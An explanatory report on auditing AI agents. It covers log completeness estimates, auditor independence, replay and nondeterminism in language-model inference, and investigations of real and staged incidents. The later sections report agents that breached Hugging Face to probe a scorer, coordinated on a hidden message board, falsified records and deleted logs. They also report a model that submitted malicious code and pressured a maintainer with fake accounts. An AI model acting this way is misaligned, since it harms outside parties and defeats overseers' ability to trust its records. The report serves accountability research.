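Attestation makes it much harder for an operator to swap in a recorder that omits entries. If auditors have inspected the recorder's code and found that it logs every call, they have good grounds to expect a complete log of the calls that pass through it. But attestation does not correct mistakes in the code. SWE-agent dropped its tool calls while running exactly as its developers had released it, so an attestation would have confirmed that the software was genuine even though the calls were missing. An attested recorder also does not log actions that bypass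 it.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) likewise argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) considers it a significant engineering challenge to fit language-model agents into this hardware, because the agents need a lot of memory, behave partly at random and produce output continuously. Putting only the recorder inside the protected area would be easier, but the proof would then cover only the recorder, and the agent could still send it false information.

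### Estimating how many actions are missing

Sometimes several logs exist but none is complete. If a gateway numbers every action, gaps in the numbers reveal lost entries. Without such numbering, an auditor can estimate the total from how much the logs overlap. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, adapts capture-recapture, a method for counting hidden populations from incomplete lists. With two logs, the estimate is:

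actions in neither log ≈ (only in log A × only in log B) ÷ in both logs

Suppose 200 actions appear in both logs, 60 only in log A and 40 only in log B. Log A then contains 200 of log B's 240 actions, or five-sixths. If log A recorded the same share of all actions, its 260 entries are five-sixths of a total of about 312. The two logs together list 300, so about 12 actions are missing from both. The formula also gives 60 × 40 ÷ 200 = 12.

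Theodoro tested the method by replaying recorded agent sessions while interrupting the programs that carried the log data. The method used two lists of actions. One combined the logs from the sending and receiving sides, and the other came from the final state of the system, such as which records had changed. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions appeared in no log. The method's 95% range contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs, and its best estimate was typically off by about 4 actions in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, apparently caused largely by the laptop sleeping or running low on battery. If those count as failures, the result is 269 of 300.

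The method assumes that the two logs lose actions independently of each other. When Theodoro used only the sending and receiving logs, which had lost data in the same interruptions, the range contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs. In a simulation, he made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that leave no trace in the system's final state, and the range then contained the true total only 18.7% of the time. The range was barely wider than before, so an auditor would have had no warning.

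An agent that hid one kind of action could cause this kind of loss, and agents have deleted entries from their own logs. The method is therefore better suited to accidental losses than to concealment. It also can't identify the missing actions, so an estimate of 12 could mean 12 harmless file reads or 11 file reads and a database deletion.

Numbering actions at a gateway gives a more precise total than the overlap method when every action passes through the gateway and entries are lost independently. But in a simulation where 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, the range based on the numbers almost never contained the true total, while the overlap method's range contained it 92.6% of the time.

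### How independent the writers and the auditor are

A second writer's record is of little use to an auditor if the writer will change it at the operator's request. Zhao's proof assumes this doesn't happen, and Figuera assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest. In Zhao's example, other teams at the same firm run the mail gateway and the authorisation server. Their records may be enough for the firm's own auditors, but a customer in a dispute with the firm would want a record kept by someone outside it.

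Matching records are more convincing when their writers have opposing interests. PocketOS's founder and Railway disagreed in public about who was to blame for the deletion, yet both published the same command. Their agreement on the command is better evidence than two matching logs from one company would be. Two logs can also fail together without collusion, as Theodoro's did when one interruption affected both.

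The auditor may not be independent either, especially if it is an AI agent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three aspects of independence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's software shares with the agent | The evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
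| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools or hosting, with a different model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the operator pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records with outside checkpoints |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No learned component, and fixed checks that others can repeat | Records from attested hardware |

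The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an attacker needs to defeat only one. A regulator's auditor who used the same model as the agent and relied on the agent's own account would get 0. This rule can be too blunt, because the three scales may not be comparable. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, which use assumed values rather than measurements, an internal team with different software and attested records does better than an audit graded 2 on all three scales, although the team's overall grade is only 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to publish all three grades.

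Shared software matters because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent and its AI auditor each miss a given fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the agent and the auditor each miss a fault 10% of the time (p = 10%), both miss it 1% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 10% of the time if they always make the same ones (ρ = 1). Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were only as informative as about two independent judges, which implies a ρ of about 0.44. At that value, both miss the fault about 5% of the time, so the auditor would overlook roughly half of the faults that the agent had missed. Those judges were scoring generated text, and the correlation may be different for auditors of logs.

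Even the highest evidence grade doesn't show that a record is complete, because the grade depends on who could have altered the record, not on what it covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that hashes public web pages. The company found that its software had stopped reading 74 of them at a limit of about 8 MB. The hash of such a page can be correct, signed and attested but cover only the first part of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to state, for each record they rely on, whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it left out and why.

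## Checking a log by running the device again

An auditor can also check a log by replay, which means running the device's software again on the recorded inputs and seeing whether it produces the recorded outputs. The recorder can leave out anything the rerun will recompute from the software's earlier state. But it has to store the starting state and every input from outside, including sensor readings, messages, clock times and random numbers.

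Suppose a delivery robot's software stops the wheels whenever an obstacle is less than 50 cm away. The log lists distances of 80, 62 and 47 cm, with the command "go" for each. Rerunning the software on these distances gives "stop" for the third, so either someone changed the log or the robot was running different software. But if someone had also changed the 47 to 57, the rerun would match the log. A rerun tests only whether the logged outputs follow from the logged inputs. To check the inputs, the auditor needs other evidence, such as readings from a second sensor.

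Many logs contain too little information for replay. For example, the draft robot standard's default is one camera image every ten seconds, which is far too few to replay a robot that steers by video.

### Computers that audit one another

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) applied replay to networks of computers that belong to different organisations. Each computer, or node, keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, along with regular snapshots of its state. With every message, the sender includes a signed hash of its log so far, and the recipient replies with a signed hash of its own log. A node's partners therefore act as second writers, because they hold signed hashes that its log has to match.

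Every node also has a few witnesses, which are other nodes that audit it as follows:

1. The witness collects the signed hashes that the node has sent to others.
2. It requests the node's log and checks that a single chain fits all of those hashes, in case the node keeps different logs for different partners.
3. It starts a reference copy of the node's software from a snapshot and feeds in the logged inputs.
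4. It compares the outputs with those in the log.

The software must be deterministic, meaning that the same state and inputs always give the same outputs. One wrong output is then proof of a fault. The witness can pass the signed hash and the relevant part of the log to anyone, who can repeat the check without trusting the witness. PeerReview calls a node with a proven fault "exposed". A node that ignores a message or doesn't hand over its log is only "suspected", because a network fault could have the same effect. A suspected node can clear itself by responding.

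To make ordinary software deterministic, developers have to store the starting value of any random number generator and the time of each event. For a file server, the researchers also had to write a 467-line patch for the Linux kernel, because the file system chose where to put data partly at random.

In a test on an email service, three nodes colluded to hide a stored item, and PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply. Replaying logs was the main source of overhead. With two witnesses per file server, each server could handle only about a third of its normal load, because it also had to repeat the work of two others. When requests came in bursts, postponing audits to quiet periods recovered almost all of the lost capacity. In the email service, giving each node five witnesses raised its average network traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits a second, and its log grew by 14.4 MB an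 hour.

### Replaying a whole computer

Developers have to adapt each program to PeerReview. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by running unmodified programs inside a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a complete computer. The recorder logs each outside input and the exact point in the program at which it arrived. It identifies that point by the instruction the program had reached and the number of branches it had taken, because clock time is too imprecise. The recorder does not log what the program reads from its original disk, because the auditor has a copy of that disk.

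The researchers tested whether the system could detect cheating in Counterstrike, an online shooting game. The players agree on a copy of the game, and any player can later request another's log and replay it. The researchers examined 26 cheats from internet forums and concluded that replay would detect all of them, because each had to run inside the virtual machine and would make the machine behave differently from the agreed copy. When they tried four of the cheats in real games, the cheaters' logs failed the audit and the honest players' logs passed.

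A determined cheater could redesign 22 of the 26 cheats to escape detection, for example by running an aiming program on a second computer and feeding its movements into the first as if they came from a mouse. The other four would fail replay in any form, because they do things that no correct run of the game allows, such as letting a player fire after running out of ammunition.

The players also had to disable software installation during the game. Otherwise a player could download a cheat, and the replay would repeat the download and still match the log. Auditors of coding agents would face the same problem, since these agents install software as part of their normal work.

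Recording reduced the game's frame rate by 13%, from 158 to 137 frames a second, and produced a compressed log of about 148 MB an hour. Replaying the log took about as long as playing the game. An auditor can save time by replaying only the stretch between two snapshots, but a fault in an unchecked stretch may corrupt the program's state without causing any mismatch later.

### Why a language model gives different answers

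Replay is harder when the software includes a neural network. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the serving software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A recorder can store the seed that determines the random choices, or the operator can set the "temperature" to zero so the software always picks the most likely token. With either method, every rerun should in theory give the same text.

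*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so an auditor who reran the prompt once would have had at most a 7.8% chance of reproducing a logged answer word for word, even if the log was accurate.

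The differences come from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which its graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers depends on the batch size. The model's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server was. An exact replay would need other users' traffic as an input, but the operator's logging system does not record it.

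The rounding error is usually too small to change which token the software picks. When two tokens are almost tied, though, it can change the choice, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, and again on a server with other traffic. The two answers to a request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed for all 512. After diverging, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

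### The cost of repeatable answers

Thinking Machines Lab removed the differences by making the GPU add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but generating answers this way was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown, about 34%, in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

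The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together in SGLang, and only one needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower method, and the server's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. Their own system, LLM-42, generates text at full speed. It then recomputes the tokens in groups of fixed size and replaces any that differ, but only for requests that need a repeatable answer. More than half of those requests needed no replacements.

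*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the ordinary fast arithmetic and pads each batch to the same size while the model generates text. On one large model, a single step took 19.4 milliseconds on an ordinary server, 88.4 with a fixed order of addition and 32.6 with CoRun. Across the models tested, CoRun produced 15 to 324% more output than the fixed-order method. These figures come from different models and machines, so they do not reliably rank the systems. They do suggest that an operator could provide repeatable answers for an agent that makes payments, for example, without slowing everyone else's requests by half.

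CoRun guarantees the same answer only with the same model weights, settings, hardware and software, and with the model divided among the GPUs in the same way. An operator that runs an open-weight model can archive most of this. An operator that rents a model depends on the provider to do so, and if the provider withdraws that version, nobody else can rerun it. A contract could require the provider to keep old versions available for as long as the operator keeps its logs.

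### Checking which model wrote the text

An operator might claim that a well-tested model made a decision when a cheaper one actually made it. An auditor with a trusted copy of the stated model can check this without having the copy write a new answer. The auditor gives the copy the prompt and the logged answer together, then checks whether it would have picked each token in the answer, given the logged text before it.

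Each check starts from the logged text, so a mismatch at one token does not cause mismatches at later ones. Comparing whole answers would have rejected at least 92% of honest logs in the Feynman test, whereas checking them token by token should show disagreement at only a few positions. The check is also efficient because the model can process all the logged tokens in parallel. Gond and colleagues describe this kind of recomputation as typically 10 to 100 times more efficient than generating text.

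LLM-42 uses the method to catch a server's own rounding differences, so its results give no error rate for catching a provider that has secretly substituted another model. A very different model should disagree with the trusted copy often, including at tokens where the copy gives one choice a much higher probability than the others. A slightly compressed version of the same model would be harder to distinguish from rounding differences, and an auditor would have to measure how often genuine logs disagree with the copy before choosing a threshold. If the software picked tokens at random, the auditor also needs the seed and the exact way the software used it.

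The provider can also store an activation fingerprint, a compact summary of the model's internal calculations, while the model writes. An auditor with the same weights can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the stored one, allowing for rounding differences. This gives the auditor more to compare than the text alone, but the provider has to cooperate from the start.

If the weights are secret, a provider could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular model produced the output but does not reveal the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the output, so it is more practical for an occasional disputed decision than for every step of a long run.

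An operator could get around all of these methods. After an accident, it could write a more flattering prompt, run the stated model on it and log the result. The prompt, model and answer would all match. To detect this, the auditor would need a checkpoint from before the accident or the provider's own copy of the request.

### A mismatch at step six

Suppose an agent at a booking company investigates a login error in ten steps. At each step the model proposes a tool call, and the harness runs it and logs the result. An auditor later replays the run with the same model. The auditor gives the model the recorded results instead of calling the tools again, because the files and web pages may have changed and a real call could repeat any harm the original call caused.

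The first five steps match. At step six, the agent opens the settings for the live system in the log, but those for the test system in the rerun. The five matches are good evidence that the recorded inputs and the stated model were enough to produce those calls, but not that the tool results were true. The mismatch has several possible causes.

| Possible cause | How the auditor could investigate |
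|---|---|
| Rounding tipped a close choice | Repeat step six many times and see how often each call appears |
| The log lacks an input, such as a hidden instruction | Compare the log with the provider's copy of the request |
| The provider had changed the model | Ask for the version history and replay other runs from that day |
| Someone altered the entry | Compare it with an earlier checkpoint or a second writer's record |

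How suspicious the auditor should be depends on how repeatable the model is. Assume that on an ordinary server an honest rerun reproduces each tool call 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of matching all ten is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

About 40% of honest logs would then have at least one mismatch, so a single mismatch would mean little. On a server with repeatable answers and an identical setup, honest and complete logs should always match. A mismatch there would be strong evidence that the model, the inputs or the log had changed, but it wouldn't show which.

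The auditor also has to decide how to continue. If the rerun opens the test settings, the log contains no result to feed back, because the agent never opened that file in the original run. The results recorded for later steps don't fit either, because they followed a different call. It is better to restore the logged call and rerun steps seven to ten from the logged history. If they match the log, the discrepancy is confined to step six.

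Hiding passwords and access tokens in a log causes a similar problem, because the rerun needs them. *TraceCompiler* (2026) recovers hidden tokens from runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents. The simulator is deterministic, so repeating the logged calls produces the original tokens. But the researchers had to choose which token to put in each gap, so their reconstruction of where each token came from partly reflects those choices. A live service would normally issue new tokens, and the original ones would stay hidden.

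### Reproducing an action is not explaining it

An accountable virtual machine cannot detect a bug in the agreed software, because the bug recurs in the replay and the audit passes. A replay would miss an agent's bad decision for the same reason. If PocketOS could have replayed its agent perfectly, the model would again have found the token and generated the request to delete the volume. The match would have been evidence that the log accurately recorded what the model received and wrote, but it would not have explained why the model treated the deletion as safe.

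Replay lets investigators experiment by changing one input at a time and rerunning the agent against a simulated host. They could label the volume "live", for example, or remove the token from the unrelated file. If the model usually issues the deletion command with the original inputs but almost never does when the volume is labeled, the missing label was probably one of the causes. They would need many runs of each version, because a difference between two single runs could be due to chance. *TraceCompiler* proposes a similar test for access tokens, in which researchers would withhold or swap each token and check whether the simulator still accepts the call.

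Such an experiment tests whether an input mattered, not how the model used it. It also takes a lot of work when a run has thousands of inputs or several agents. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) studied attacks that spread between agents and concluded that a log does not establish causality just by being long and detailed. Ordinary protocol logs recorded what the agents had advertised and exchanged, but not how this led to the final harm. The researchers identified the responsible agent more accurately with a log that also linked who was authorised to do the task, which agent actually received the message and by what route, where an agent first used its authority to act on it, and what verifiably happened as a result. With those links, investigators would have far fewer inputs to test by replay.

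### When the logs are lost

Replay needs a log, but sometimes only the agents' final text survives, perhaps because someone pasted it into a report or an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, a way to recover which agent wrote which part. Each agent has a secret key, which its software uses to make some tokens slightly more likely than others. Readers should not notice the change, and it had no significant effect on accuracy in two sets of maths problems.

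An auditor who holds all the keys then scores short stretches of the text against each one. For agent a and a stretch of w tokens starting at position t, the score is an average:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × [xₜ(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)]

Here x measures how well a single token fits that agent's key. The agent with the highest score probably wrote the stretch. When a different agent takes the highest score and keeps it, the change marks a boundary between authors.

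In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that guessed from the text alone were right for at most 32%. Two existing watermarking methods, which also hide a signal in the text, reached 74 to 84% when the researchers gave each agent its own key, so the improvement over them is modest.

Finding the agent at fault is much harder. The researchers removed every agent's name from transcripts of failed runs and used three standard methods to decide which agent had caused the failure. The methods were right at most 4% of the time without the hidden signal and 21.5 to 24.5% of the time with it. When the transcripts had both the names and the signal, the same methods were right 33 to 54% of the time, so much of the difficulty comes from diagnosing the failure rather than from the missing names. An investigator could use such a result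 as a lead, but it would be wrong to discipline a supplier based on it.

The agents' developers must build in the signal beforehand, and heavy rewriting gradually erases it. The method also does not address an adversary who forges another agent's signal or removes its own. It works only on text, so it could not have recovered the PocketOS agent's search for a token or its request to delete the volume. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, treats this kind of recovery as a fallback and not a substitute for logging, because it can neither establish whether an agent followed a rule nor repair a record that someone has altered.

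## What logs have shown in accident and incident investigations

Investigators usually have a log, but they have difficulty working out the cause from its entries. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues divide an investigation into four stages: gathering information, analysing the facts, drawing conclusions and, if necessary, putting remedies in place. Most of the difficulty is in analysing the facts.

### From entries to causes

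An investigator starts by combining every available record into one timeline. Clocks on different machines rarely agree, so the investigator looks for an event that two records share. Suppose an agent's harness logged a request at 14:03:10, and the company that received it logged it at 14:05:10. The company's clock is about two minutes ahead, so the investigator subtracts two minutes from all the company's entries. A second shared event some hours later would show whether the gap stays constant or one clock runs faster than the other.

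The investigator then links the events. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues use why-because analysis, in which the investigator puts the accident at the top of a diagram, asks why it happened, writes the answers underneath and then asks the same of each answer. The answers can include "unevents", things that should have happened but did not. Each link has to pass a counterfactual test, meaning that the upper event would not have happened without the lower one.

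The diagram for Rose's case has two accidents at the top, her fall and the missed alarm. The robot had four ways to learn that she had fallen: hearing her call, detecting the fall with its own sensors, receiving data from sensors around the home, or receiving a signal from her alarm bracelet. All four failed. Disinfectant had damaged the robot's own sensors, but undamaged sensors would not have helped, because the robot had also lost the connection to the home hub that it needed to raise the alarm. On a strict reading of the test, the damaged sensors therefore did not cause the missed alarm. The investigators still had good reason to report the damage, because it could cause the next missed alarm once the connection was working again.

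Witnesses often give competing explanations, and the investigator has to find evidence that fits only one of them. Because testimony can be unreliable, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues want forensic evidence to support any causal claim based on it. Webb and colleagues would treat a robot's explanation of its own behaviour with similar caution.

### Staged robot accidents

RoboTIPS, the British project that developed the ethical black box, tested its recorder by staging accidents with volunteers. The first was a version of Rose's accident, which the team piloted in April 2022 and ran in full that July. Both times, two investigators who had not seen the accident correctly worked out the robot's part in it. Winfield (2022), in *Our first mock social robot accident and investigation*, credits the pilot's success to close examination of the recorder's data alongside witness testimony that was "not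 always reliable". In June 2023 the team staged only the investigation of a harm, because acting out the harm would have raised ethical problems. In the scenario, a young girl had become attached to a robot dog, and a software virus then changed its behaviour. The investigators used the recorder's data and witness testimony to find the cause of the misbehaviour.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of a third exercise, held in February 2024. In the scenario, Paul, a warehouse worker, wears a powered exoskeleton that helps his arms lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then ignores his manager's advice to take a break and carries on without a supervisor, and a box falls on his face. The volunteers improvised their lines, and the two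 investigators arrived only after the performance.

The manager thought the box fell because Paul was upset and had made a wrong movement, while Paul said that the exoskeleton had stopped responding. The recorder was designed to store twelve values a second, covering the muscle sensors, the commands to the arms, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. When Paul fell, every value dropped to zero, which the investigators took as proof that the exoskeleton had lost power. A broken link between the device and the recorder might also produce zeros, but the paramedic had been unable to move Paul's arm because the exoskeleton was stiff, which fits a power loss better. The organisers had cut the power, as planned.

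The log was much less useful for the scuffle. It recorded no arm movements at that moment, which suggests that Paul did not push Mike. However, an unplanned fault had kept the muscle sensors' data out of the recorder, so the investigators had little confidence in this conclusion. The log could also have missed a quick shove, because its readings were a second apart.

The investigators could learn about the argument, the manager's advice and Paul's decision not to wait for a replacement supervisor only from interviews. Two of the four recommendations are based on those interviews, namely that co-workers keep a safe distance and that an instruction to stop work be binding. The other two, a fail-safe for power loss and an alarm for failed muscle sensors, are based on the log and the gap in it.

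These exercises show that investigators can make good use of a recorder, but no second team investigated the same accident without one, so we can't tell how much it improves their conclusions. A team that had heard only Paul and the paramedic might still have suspected a power failure. RoboTIPS could test this with little extra effort by giving some teams only the interviews.

### The attack on Hugging Face

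In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. They then reported on the incident on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

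The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through a known weakness. This is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to share an unsanctioned message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

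The investigators planned one two-day visit but made three. On the first, they received about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning. On the second visit, the investigators began tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them and realised that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI later estimated that the transcripts it had selected covered about 30% of that activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

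The investigators had planned to stop after the first two days, but the larger collection led to two findings they would otherwise have missed. "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the others' work. The investigators had taken it for a stage in a joint project. They also discovered, only on the third visit, that agents had falsified some of the records.

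### Rebuilding the timeline

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 10:00 at its 200th action and 10:10 at its 240th, they would place the 220th at 10:05.

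To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the others, making about 139,000 estimates. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. But the times that agents saw tended to be clustered together, so the test mostly covered stretches where estimating was easy. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were off by at most a few minutes. The method is accurate enough to follow an attack over several days, but not always to tell which of two agents did something first.

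The investigators could also compare the transcripts with a second record, the message board. They picked 100 messages at random and had an AI model search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93, and for another six it found the likely agent but not the action. The investigators concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps or ended early, they estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the board's activity in them.

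### What the records established

Wijk and colleagues could follow the attack from one agent to the next by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. On 9 July the agent that had started the board asked whether anyone had login details for Hugging Face. Another agent found working ones the next day and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack climbed from about 20% to over 90%.

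The apparent motive was to find out how the test's scoring program worked. An AI model labelled the reasons that 100 agents wrote down as they joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scoring program in 97 of them, and in solutions or other agents' runs in 89. When it had to pick one main motive, it chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or runs for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

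The agents' conduct is further evidence. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a solution. The agent that had organised much of the earlier work seemed to lose interest in the attack once others found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the test's target programs.

Agents cared about the scorer because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating. The transcripts were good evidence that the agents expected this check, but the investigators had to learn from OpenAI whether it existed. As they understood it, OpenAI had not built one.

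The agents also often wrote that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to join, and another avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to do so.

The investigation left some important questions open. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them, but could not identify it or determine whether the agents would have succeeded in cheating. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

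The investigators also had no access to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so they could not rerun the test with only solvable tasks, for example. The impossible tasks are a plausible cause of the attack, because they pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, but the investigators did not test this.

### AI models as readers

The 1,300 transcripts were too long for three people to read, often running to many millions of tokens each. Even at two million tokens each, or roughly 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and about 65 working years for all of them. Wijk and colleagues instead used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI gave them, or roughly $300 a transcript.

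The model went through the whole collection twelve times, looking for one kind of behaviour each time, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. It listed the relevant entries and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance. Another copy of the model then studied the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a report. These reports ran to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only parts of them.

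The investigators describe their AI readers as often unreliable. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, which were found only after follow-up work and a search aimed specifically at tampering. The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its conduct look better than it was. In one case, a second reader thought the first had overstated how worrying an agent's conduct was. The investigators believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

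GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposed scale for auditors gives the lowest grade to an auditor that shares a model with the agent it audits. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have caught any.

How much to trust the readers depends on what they had to find. When a reader traces a message to the action that wrote it, a person can quickly check the answer in the transcript. A judgement about why an agent joined the attack takes much longer to check, because it depends on everything the agent had read by then. A report that something never happened is even less reliable, since the reader may have missed it, much as the models in the Hearsay tests missed many small alterations. The finding that agents rarely wrote about hiding from people therefore deserves less confidence than the finding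 that they attacked Hugging Face.

### Who should write the log

Agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators looked for larger or subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out.

Agents also edited or deleted logs they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, which a different system had written. This supports keeping the main log, and the program that writes it, out of reach of the agent's tools. The falsified entries show that this is not enough, because a recorder the agent cannot reach may still rely on information the agent can alter. A second recorder can expose such entries if it makes its own observations.

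In this case the message board partly served that purpose, although the agents wrote its contents. The investigators saw agents try to change or delete messages but never saw one succeed. Both main collections came from OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face's server logs would have been a more independent check on what the agents did there, although the investigation did not set out to measure the extent of the break-in.

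### Testing explanations by replay

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes how AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking skills. The test gave agents access to the open internet and ran with some safety filters off. The first sign of trouble was in the network traffic, and the agents' own logs became useful afterwards.

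On his blog, software developer Willison quotes the main figures from AISI's technical paper. In 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

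One possible explanation is that the model thought the people involved were part of the test, though the evidence in its written reasoning is mixed. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model wrote that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably real, yet it appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the scenario.

AISI followed this up in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) by replaying the scenario with details changed to see how often the model attacked under each version. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When AISI asked it separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

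These results make it less likely that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, or that it could not recognise the harm. They do not entirely rule out the first explanation, because a model that suspects it is being tested may treat the statement that someone is real as part of the test. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but also wrote more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

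In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This judgement is more persuasive than a reassuring one would have been, because a company has an interest in playing down its model's faults. But it describes what the model did, and the replays are better evidence of why the model did it.

### Access, redaction, scale and time

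| | Exoskeleton accident | Hugging Face attack | AISI's July test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Two volunteers | Three outsiders | AISI, with a separate assessment by Anthropic |
| Access | The scene, the device, six witnesses and the recorder's data | Data that OpenAI supplied and talks with nine researchers, but not the main model | AISI's own test records, and the model for replays |
| Redaction | Not an issue in a staged event | OpenAI could remove non-public information | AISI decided what to publish about its own test |
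| Scale | Up to twelve values a second from one device | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | 122 attempts |
| Time | One day | Six days on site, and four weeks from agreement to report | About twelve weeks from detection to the replay results |

The Hugging Face investigators had by far the most data, but AISI could test causes better because it could run the model again. Changing one detail and running the model a few hundred more times can answer questions that thousands more pages of the original log would not.

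Redaction mainly affected what readers of the Hugging Face report can check for themselves. OpenAI limited the report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They stated that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

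### What an incident report needs

A year before these incidents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identified the data an investigator would need by starting from the possible causes. It groups them into system factors, such as training and the software around the model; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misreading an input. The paper uses "cognitive" to classify visible failures, without assuming that an agent thinks as people do.

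In the Hugging Face attack, the impossible tasks were a contextual factor, and the mistaken belief about the scorer was a cognitive error. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which may have been a system factor. An OpenAI researcher mentioned this training to the investigators, but it was outside the scope of their investigation.

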